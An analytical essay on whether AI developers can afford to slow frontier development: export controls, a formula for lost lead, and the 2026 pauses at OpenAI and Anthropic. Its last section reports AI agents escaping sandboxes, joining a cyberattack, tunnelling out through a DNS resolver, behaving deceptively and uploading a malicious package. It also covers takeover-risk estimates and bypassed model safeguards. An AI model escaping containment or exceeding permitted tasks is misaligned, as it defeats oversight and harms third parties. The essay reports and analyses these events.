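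### Do export controls make a slowdown affordable?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls make a US slowdown feasible. A rival without enough chips couldn't respond by speeding up sharply, so the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. American companies could also keep installing chips during a pause in training, so they would have more when they resumed.

The Institute for Progress estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million H200s that year would give it more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

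If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, it would add to China's supply the equivalent of more than half of Huawei's 2026 production. The Council claims that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This overstates the gap, because on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The actual gap is still very large, but it has given American developers a lead of only a few months in general ability, so export controls create little room for a slowdown.

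Critics reply that controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Chinese suppliers are on track to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips seemed to roll out faster as controls tightened, and that developers are optimising more models for them. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips and reportedly used them for some of its training, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei didn't specify which stage.

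A large share of a market that is short of chips is weak evidence of self-sufficiency. Beijing would probably have supported its own chipmakers anyway, as its refusal of the American H200 chip suggests. Even so, the critics may be right about the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, although Nvidia will also get more compute from each unit of memory.

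The critics also argue that chip controls make any American call for restraint look like containment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November rule as aiming to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after the rule took effect, and Amodei's essay calls for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls. An official in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the slowdown and the controls had the same purpose.

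In the stag hunt, chip controls therefore make restraint more attractive to China by reducing what it could gain by racing alone, but they also reduce its confidence that the United States wants mutual restraint. For a pause of a few months, the first effect seems more important, because China doesn't have to agree to anything and has few ways of getting more chips in time. A slowdown lasting years would need China's cooperation, and the loss of trust could then outweigh the benefit of limiting its chips.

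A developer that relies on export controls also relies on Washington to keep them. In November, Trump suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). The same concern could lead a president to loosen the controls during a pause.

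## How much lead a slowdown of a given length costs

A leader that stops for six months doesn't always lose six months of its lead, because a follower that relies on copying slows down too. A simple formula illustrates how much this matters, but it isn't a forecast, since nobody has measured all of its inputs.

lead afterwards = L + r·s − g·s·(1 − f·(1 − r))

L is the starting lead and s is the length of the slowdown, both in months. The leader's speed during the slowdown, as a fraction of its normal speed, is r, which is 0 if it stops. The follower's normal speed divided by the leader's is g, so the gap normally stays the same when g = 1. The share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader continuing to advance is f.

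If the leader stops completely and g = 1, the formula shortens to L − s(1 − f).

| Lead at the start | f | Lead after six weeks | Lead after six months | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0 | 5.5 | 1 | 7 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 14 months |
| 4 months | 0 | 2.5 | −2 | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 3.25 | 1 | 8 months |

The −2 means that the follower ends up two months ahead.

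If the leader slows down without stopping, its lead shrinks by s(1 − r)(1 − f), again with g = 1. A year at half speed therefore shrinks the lead by as much as a six-month stop, which is three months if f is 0.5. But the slowdown gives safety researchers twice as long to work, which is a reason to slow down for longer instead of stopping.

### Which input matters most

An L of seven months is Epoch AI's average gap for China between 2023 and 2025, and an L of four months is close to the public gap in late 2026.

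The value of g depends on whether progress is measured in index points or in months. Between the releases of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose by 11.2 points and the best American score by 12.2, which makes g about 0.9. But over the same 8.3 months, the Chinese lag fell from 6.7 months to 4.4, so Chinese developers covered 10.6 months of American progress, which makes g about 1.3. With g at 1.3 and f at 0, a six-month stop would turn a seven-month lead into a deficit of about three weeks.

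There is even less evidence for f. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those developed in China and those that come from the United States. The American share includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, and practice environments bought from American suppliers. Smuggled chips keep working when American laboratories stop, so f must be smaller than the American share. But f is probably above zero, because slowing American companies would leave Chinese ones with less to distil or steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*.

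For a complete stop, L and f matter most, and together they move the date when the lead runs out from four months to 14. For the slowdowns that developers have tried, r matters much more. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining while other research continues, and Lifland's estimate that it sets dangerous capabilities back by two or three days implies an r of about 0.94. A "six-week pause" could therefore shrink the lead by two or three days at most if it resembles Anthropic's, or by six weeks, about seventeen times as much, if all research stops.

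### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the follower slows as soon as the leader stops, but followers can keep learning from existing models for a while. Suppose f is 0.5 but the follower slows only after three months. A six-week stop then shortens the lead by the full six weeks, so the follower's dependence on copying does little to protect the lead during a short pause. A six-month stop cuts a seven-month lead to 2.5 months instead of 4. If the stop continues, that lead runs out after 11 months instead of 14, and a four-month lead runs out after five months instead of eight.

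Withholding finished models needs a different calculation, because the leader's research and its releases no longer move together. If every American developer kept its new models private for six months but continued its research at normal speed, the leader would advance by six months and a follower with an f of 0.5 by perhaps three. The real lead would grow from seven months to ten while the lead in released models fell to four. (This assumes that copying dries up at once, so the true changes would favour the follower more.)

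Theft could eliminate the lead in a day. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it by distilling models or stealing weights and research secrets. Some pauses therefore reduce the expected lead by less than their length suggests. Suppose a company with a seven-month lead has a 40% chance of losing all of it to theft, and a six-week pause for security work would shorten the lead to 5.5 months but cut that chance to 15%. Its expected lead is 4.2 months without the pause (7 × 0.6) and about 4.7 months with it (5.5 × 0.85). The percentages are invented, and the work might not require a pause, but a company with poor security could increase its expected lead by pausing.

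The comparison also assumes that a developer that doesn't slow down will avoid setbacks. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented some of these setbacks, the developer would lose less of its lead than the formula implies.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a given length means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can complete tasks only about a third as long.

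Suppose AI tools double the leader's research speed but not the follower's, and f is 0. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, a six-month stop still cuts a seven-month lead to one month. But without the stop, the lead would have grown to 13 months (7 + 12 − 6), so stopping reduces it by 12 months instead of six. If the follower's research speed has also doubled, the follower makes 12 months of progress during the stop. It catches up after three and a half months and finishes five months ahead.

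People disagree about how close this is to reality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

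Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. During a pause, a follower working at 1.4 times the old pace would take five months to close a seven-month gap, compared with three and a half at double speed.

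Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR and Anthropic also disagree about what the acceleration means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

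The acceleration is probably real, since METR's whole range is above 1, but it is too uncertain to support a precise estimate of how much lead a later month of slowdown would lose. Faster AI should also help safety researchers, so slowing down for a month later on could allow more safety progress as well as lose more lead.

### What particular slowdowns would cost

Several groups have estimated how much specific measures would delay advanced AI. The last two columns of the table below convert those delays into lost lead assuming g = 1, so the figures are rough.

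| Measure | Estimated delay | Lead lost if f = 0 | Lead lost if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 2–3 days | 1–1.5 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | 37 days | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities | About a year | 12 months | 6 months |

The estimates for the two waiting periods are from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and are for the delay to superintelligence. During a wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back, so the delay is much shorter than a complete stop would cause. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

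The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which assumes that it starts in January 2027. It would use up a four-month lead even if half of Chinese progress depended on American models. A seven-month lead would survive only if that share, f, were above about 0.42. These estimates are not independent of one another, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work.

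A cap also takes effect sooner than a wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term benefits.

Parrack is more optimistic about how much the United States can slow down. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could then run at just over half speed without losing ground. But g has been close to 1, so the scores don't show nearly that large an advantage. Both could be true if China's own research supplies about 53% of its progress (1/1.9) and copying supplies the rest. That explanation is a guess, and it depends on the 1.9 estimate, which is also a guess. If it is wrong, running at half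 speed would steadily reduce the lead.

### The nearest rival may be American

American companies are much closer to each other than to China. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on 9 June, less than seven weeks later. Their scores, 161.7 and 162.5, were statistically tied.

If f is 0, a complete six-week stop eliminates a six-week domestic lead and reduces a three-month lead to six weeks, while a six-month stop would put a company with a three-month lead three months behind. American rivals also learn from each other, but they have enough compute to make more discoveries of their own, so f is probably lower for them than for Chinese companies.

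If one American company stops alone, Chinese developers can switch to copying its American competitors. The company then gets no protection from f, and its lead over Chinese developers also shrinks by the full length of the pause. But the United States loses almost none of its lead if another American company is level with the one that stopped. The commercial case against a single company's pause is therefore much stronger than the national-security case, which is weak. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly warns that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

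A careful company that falls behind could also lose some of its influence. Amodei argues that safety practices spread partly because rivals compete for the same staff and customers, and that a company influences others more when it leads. He thinks a company in second place still has some of this influence, so a short pause need not eliminate it.

### Spending a lead or saving it

A lead held in reserve gives a developer time to respond if a new model turns out to be dangerous, and gives its government something to bargain with. In its scenarios for AI competition in 2028, Anthropic describes the American task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". But a lead doesn't make a model any safer until somebody uses it, and theft or a fast follower can erase it before then.

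In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political support might provide. Strong international cooperation would give developers about ten years. The US government acting alone might secure one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands further work to AI systems that it hopes are safe enough. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with full cooperation and 75% with almost no effort. These are personal estimates, and the gap between them reflects much more than extra time.

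A laboratory can do some safety work without using up its lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between improving capabilities, safety research and serving customers. If it diverts compute from customers to safety research, its models still arrive on the same dates. Doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

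These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how safety research reduces risk, and a company that turned customers away might have less money for chips later. Still, the results suggest that a developer worried about its rivals should consider giving up some sales before it gives up months of research.

One proposal from Lifland and colleagues would instead protect customers by requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve them and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for everything else. Auditors would check these percentages, and companies would publish nearly all the code and results from their safety work. This would make it harder to disguise capability research as safety research, but it would also let foreign rivals read any useful results that were published.

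Smaller proposals would reduce a lead by days instead of months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring a company to test each new version of a sufficiently capable model for 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before using it internally for anything else. Training could continue during the tests, so r would stay above 0. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by only 1 or 2%, far less than a year-long slowdown would.

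Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place, such as an international agreement. A government following that plan would have to start negotiating while it still had most of its lead, because it would have less to offer with each month of delay.

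## How AI companies treated a rival's restraint before autumn 2026

Before the slowdowns of autumn 2026, there were at least five well-known occasions when an AI company held something back or outsiders asked it to. None is a clean test of how rivals respond to a pause in training, because in four of them a company restricted a product or its uses, and in the other nobody paused. But they give some idea of how quickly rivals move and how much they care what the first company is doing.

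### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth that size because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

Some researchers followed OpenAI's example. That August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish a copy but dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others.

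Two days after OpenAI's update, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of the withheld model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

The restriction therefore lasted about six months. Other developers would have built bigger language models anyway, and by August Nvidia had trained one more than five times the size of GPT-2. Withholding GPT-2 delayed its spread, but it also gave Leahy and the Brown students a reason to copy that particular model, which they would not have had if OpenAI had released it. Frontier models now cost far too much for students to copy, so the case is a better guide to how other researchers react than to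 how long a restriction would last today.

### The chatbots that stayed private

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not offer it to the public as a product. Its executives worried that a chatbot that made things up would damage Google's reputation more than it would a start-up's. Two LaMDA engineers left that year and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

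OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. That worry was part of why OpenAI hurried, but Google and Anthropic were putting off their own launches. Neither company had publicly promised to wait, so OpenAI had little way of knowing that they would.

Google's and Anthropic's restraint let OpenAI release a chatbot first, but OpenAI would probably have released one within months anyway, because it was already planning one based on GPT-4. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users after two months, and both companies abandoned their restraint soon afterwards. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, a week after Anthropic released Claude. Anthropic said it was now willing to deploy Claude because the gap between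 Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

That explanation makes sense if Anthropic waited to avoid speeding up the race, because waiting does much less to prevent that once someone else has shown what a chatbot can do. It also means that Anthropic's restraint was conditional in practice years before the company wrote such a condition into its policies.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

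In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. It called on governments to impose a pause if the developers couldn't arrange one quickly.

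No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". This was close to what the letter had asked of OpenAI, but Altman criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. There is no good reason to think the letter changed OpenAI's schedule. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April and said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

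Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Musk had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and the company released its first model, Grok, in November. Stability AI, which Mostaque then ran, released a new language model about three weeks after the letter. Neither model was more powerful than GPT-4, so neither broke the letter's terms. The pause would have suited companies whose models were below that level, since they could have used the six months to catch up.

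No company restrained itself first, so the letter doesn't prove that rivals won't match restraint, though people often cite it as proof. It shows that if everyone is asked to stop together, with no way to check and nobody in charge of starting, each company can carry on without breaking a promise. It also gave the leading companies a reason to distrust the motives of anyone trailing them who called for a pause.

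### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its models ran on classified networks. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department gave it until 27 February to allow them.

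Anthropic did not give in. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night, Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the department's classified networks.

The timing alone, a delay of hours, makes this look like the clearest case of exploitation in the industry's history, although Altman had told OpenAI's staff the day before that the company shared Anthropic's limits and would try to get an agreement that respected them. OpenAI said that its contract did so. Critics objected that the wording relied heavily on what the law already prohibited. Within days OpenAI added explicit language on domestic surveillance, and Altman conceded that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

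OpenAI already had its own defence contract, so it would probably have moved onto classified networks eventually. The dispute brought the agreement forward and removed the main competitor. The government pushed Anthropic out, which doesn't happen when a company merely delays a training run. OpenAI took Anthropic's place but partly matched its limits, a fact that the contract award alone doesn't show.

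Anthropic also gained from its refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the next day, as some ChatGPT users switched in protest. Restraint can therefore bring in business when customers can see it and understand the issue.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the hackers' head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

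OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after that announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed Britain's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on expert-level hacking tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%. With so few runs, these results don't show which model is better. A newer version of Mythos Preview then pulled ahead. AISI found that it completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 runs and, in 3 of 10 runs, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

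GPT-5.5 can't have been a response to Anthropic's restriction, because nobody trains a frontier model in two weeks. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a rival can't easily hold back in hacking while advancing in everything else, and most companies near the frontier would have reached this level of hacking ability whatever Anthropic did.

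According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 widely, but both it and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. OpenAI's approach thus partly matched Anthropic's, but OpenAI may have restricted access for its own reasons instead of following Anthropic, since both companies face the same risk of blame if a criminal uses their model in a major attack.

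The first open-weight model with similar abilities, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, took longer. Zhipu announced it in August and held the weights back for two weeks of safety testing before publishing them. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In Zhipu's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored slightly higher than the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%).

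Defenders had about five months between when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and when a roughly comparable open model was published, in line with the gap AISI had measured for earlier open models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reason to stress this result, but users can get around any open model's safeguards, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2. Zhipu couldn't have matched Anthropic's restriction for more than a few weeks without giving up open weights.

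Blanco also relays Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That is mildly reassuring, although attackers seldom announce which model they used. The head start may also have prevented attacks by giving partners time to fix many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 would have found.

This case supports acting alone more than the other four do. Rivals mostly carried on as before, but the restriction was still useful because Anthropic had a specific job for defenders to do in the time it gained, and that job didn't depend on anyone else's cooperation.

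### What companies promise if rivals are less careful

By 2026 the three leading American developers all had some form of conditional commitment in their safety policies, a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals show similar restraint. The conditions differ a good deal between developers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. In a later document on its legal obligations, OpenAI says the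 framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends some precautions for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A rival's failure to adopt the precautions could therefore be enough for Google DeepMind to do less, whereas OpenAI's condition requires a dangerous release by a rival.

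Anthropic changed the most. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop even if its rivals didn't, but earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise the pledge if other developers didn't do the same.

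On 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic replaced the pledge. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what the company will do in particular situations. The last row of the table below shows the situation that the appendix leaves out.

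| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
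| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor at that level is careless, or nobody can tell | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic can still pause in the last situation. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and it says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But a rival can't count on a pause that Anthropic has only said it would consider.

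### Who has to prove what

A clause like this makes it much safer for a company to slow first, because it protects the company against being the only one to do so. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer that slows while its rival races gets 0, so before slowing it needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow too. If it could drop its restraint the moment the rival raced, it would get about 2 instead, the payoff when both race. Slowing would then be worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, where p is the probability that the rival slows. That is more than the 2 + p from racing whenever p is above zero.

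A promise to slow down that lapses as soon as a follower races could also discourage cheating. A follower gains most from racing when the leader is bound to hold back regardless, and a conditional promise removes that advantage. This works only if the leader quickly finds out that the follower is racing.

If every company has such a clause, one careless developer, even one that is not a leader, can free all the others from their promises, including those that would willingly have kept them. GLM-5.3 looks like the sort of release that OpenAI's clause describes, if one accepts Anthropic's account of the model's safeguards. OpenAI's extra conditions limit the damage somewhat by requiring it to stay more careful than the worst offender, which gives its other rivals less of an excuse to relax. Google DeepMind's wording has no such requirement.

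OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved dangerously, while Anthropic's second commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. Unclear evidence would therefore leave OpenAI's requirements in place but would not trigger Anthropic's commitment.

Suppose a company has four rivals, each with a 90% chance of being careful, and an outsider has a 70% chance of establishing the truth about any one of them. The company's promise would hold about 75% of the time (0.93⁴) if it lapses only when someone confirms that a rival is careless, but about 16% of the time (0.63⁴) if it starts only when someone confirms that all four are careful. The companies and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the burden of proof. The numbers are invented and treat the rivals as independent.

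Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. It writes that commitments like these become useful to the extent that other developers give outsiders clear evidence of their precautions. This invites rivals to let outsiders inspect them, though so far a rival would gain little by doing so alone.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society comes from all AI developers together. It says that if one paused while others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by PC Gamer). Semafor reported that the chief executives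 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Supporters of the revision have a second argument that is less obvious but at least as good. If a company must stop whenever it judges a model too dangerous, its staff are under pressure to judge that the model isn't. A policy without an automatic pause makes it easier for them to admit that the risk is high. Some supporters also expect companies just behind the frontier to treat one company's pause as an opportunity.

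Critics reply that such clauses turn safety standards into a race to the bottom, in which each company can point to a worse one. OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be of its safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to trigger the clause, and it stands to profit from deciding that one has.

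The five cases support the companies' view that rivals rarely stop because somebody else has, and ChatGPT shows how quickly a quiet decision to wait can be undone. But they give less support to the claim that acting alone achieves nothing. Some researchers copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and OpenAI followed Anthropic in requiring registration for its strongest hacking tools. In both cases the first company had explained publicly what it was holding back and why, and others could follow without giving up much, whereas a long pause in training would set a rival back far more.

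In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes taking the decision away from companies by requiring outside testing and letting the government block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Such a law would bind careless American developers as well as careful ones, so none would need an escape clause in case a domestic rival took fewer precautions, but it wouldn't bind the Chinese developer Zhipu.

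The conditions in Anthropic's own policy may already matter. The policy counts a model as "highly capable" roughly when AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or when automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold.

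Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all such competitors are careful. The first condition seems unlikely to be met with OpenAI so close behind, and outsiders know too little about other companies' precautions to establish the second. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. This was probably more than its conditional commitments required.

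## The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed its next big training run. By early December, rivals had had ten weeks to respond to OpenAI's second pause but less than a week to respond to Anthropic's delay.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its test agents are attacking another company, and soon stops training for two weeks |
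| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new security measures |
| 11 September | Bloomberg reports that Sam Altman has told staff OpenAI is open to slowing down alongside other companies |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
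| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | Altman takes staff through three proposals for pacing AI |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces Anthropic's delay, and Altman calls for limits on superintelligence hours later |

### What OpenAI stopped

In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of their sandbox, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks from late July. Some reports date this pause to August, when OpenAI announced new security measures for its sandboxes.

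Those measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. It sent questions to a public chatbot through the resolver. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to a Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

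OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and developers' paid access to its models continued as normal. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more safeguards, so much of the computing it had used on the abandoned run probably went to waste.

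OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers probably waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

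Both pauses followed accidents, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to its own failures than of how it would react if a rival slowed down. OpenAI also hadn't given up on moving fast. On 21 September, the day after the second escape, it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which still lists building an automated AI researcher as part of its first goal.

### What Anthropic postponed

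Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and found three in which Claude models had escaped badly configured test environments and reached real computers. 千龙网 reports that one of the models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments and stopping non-essential training.

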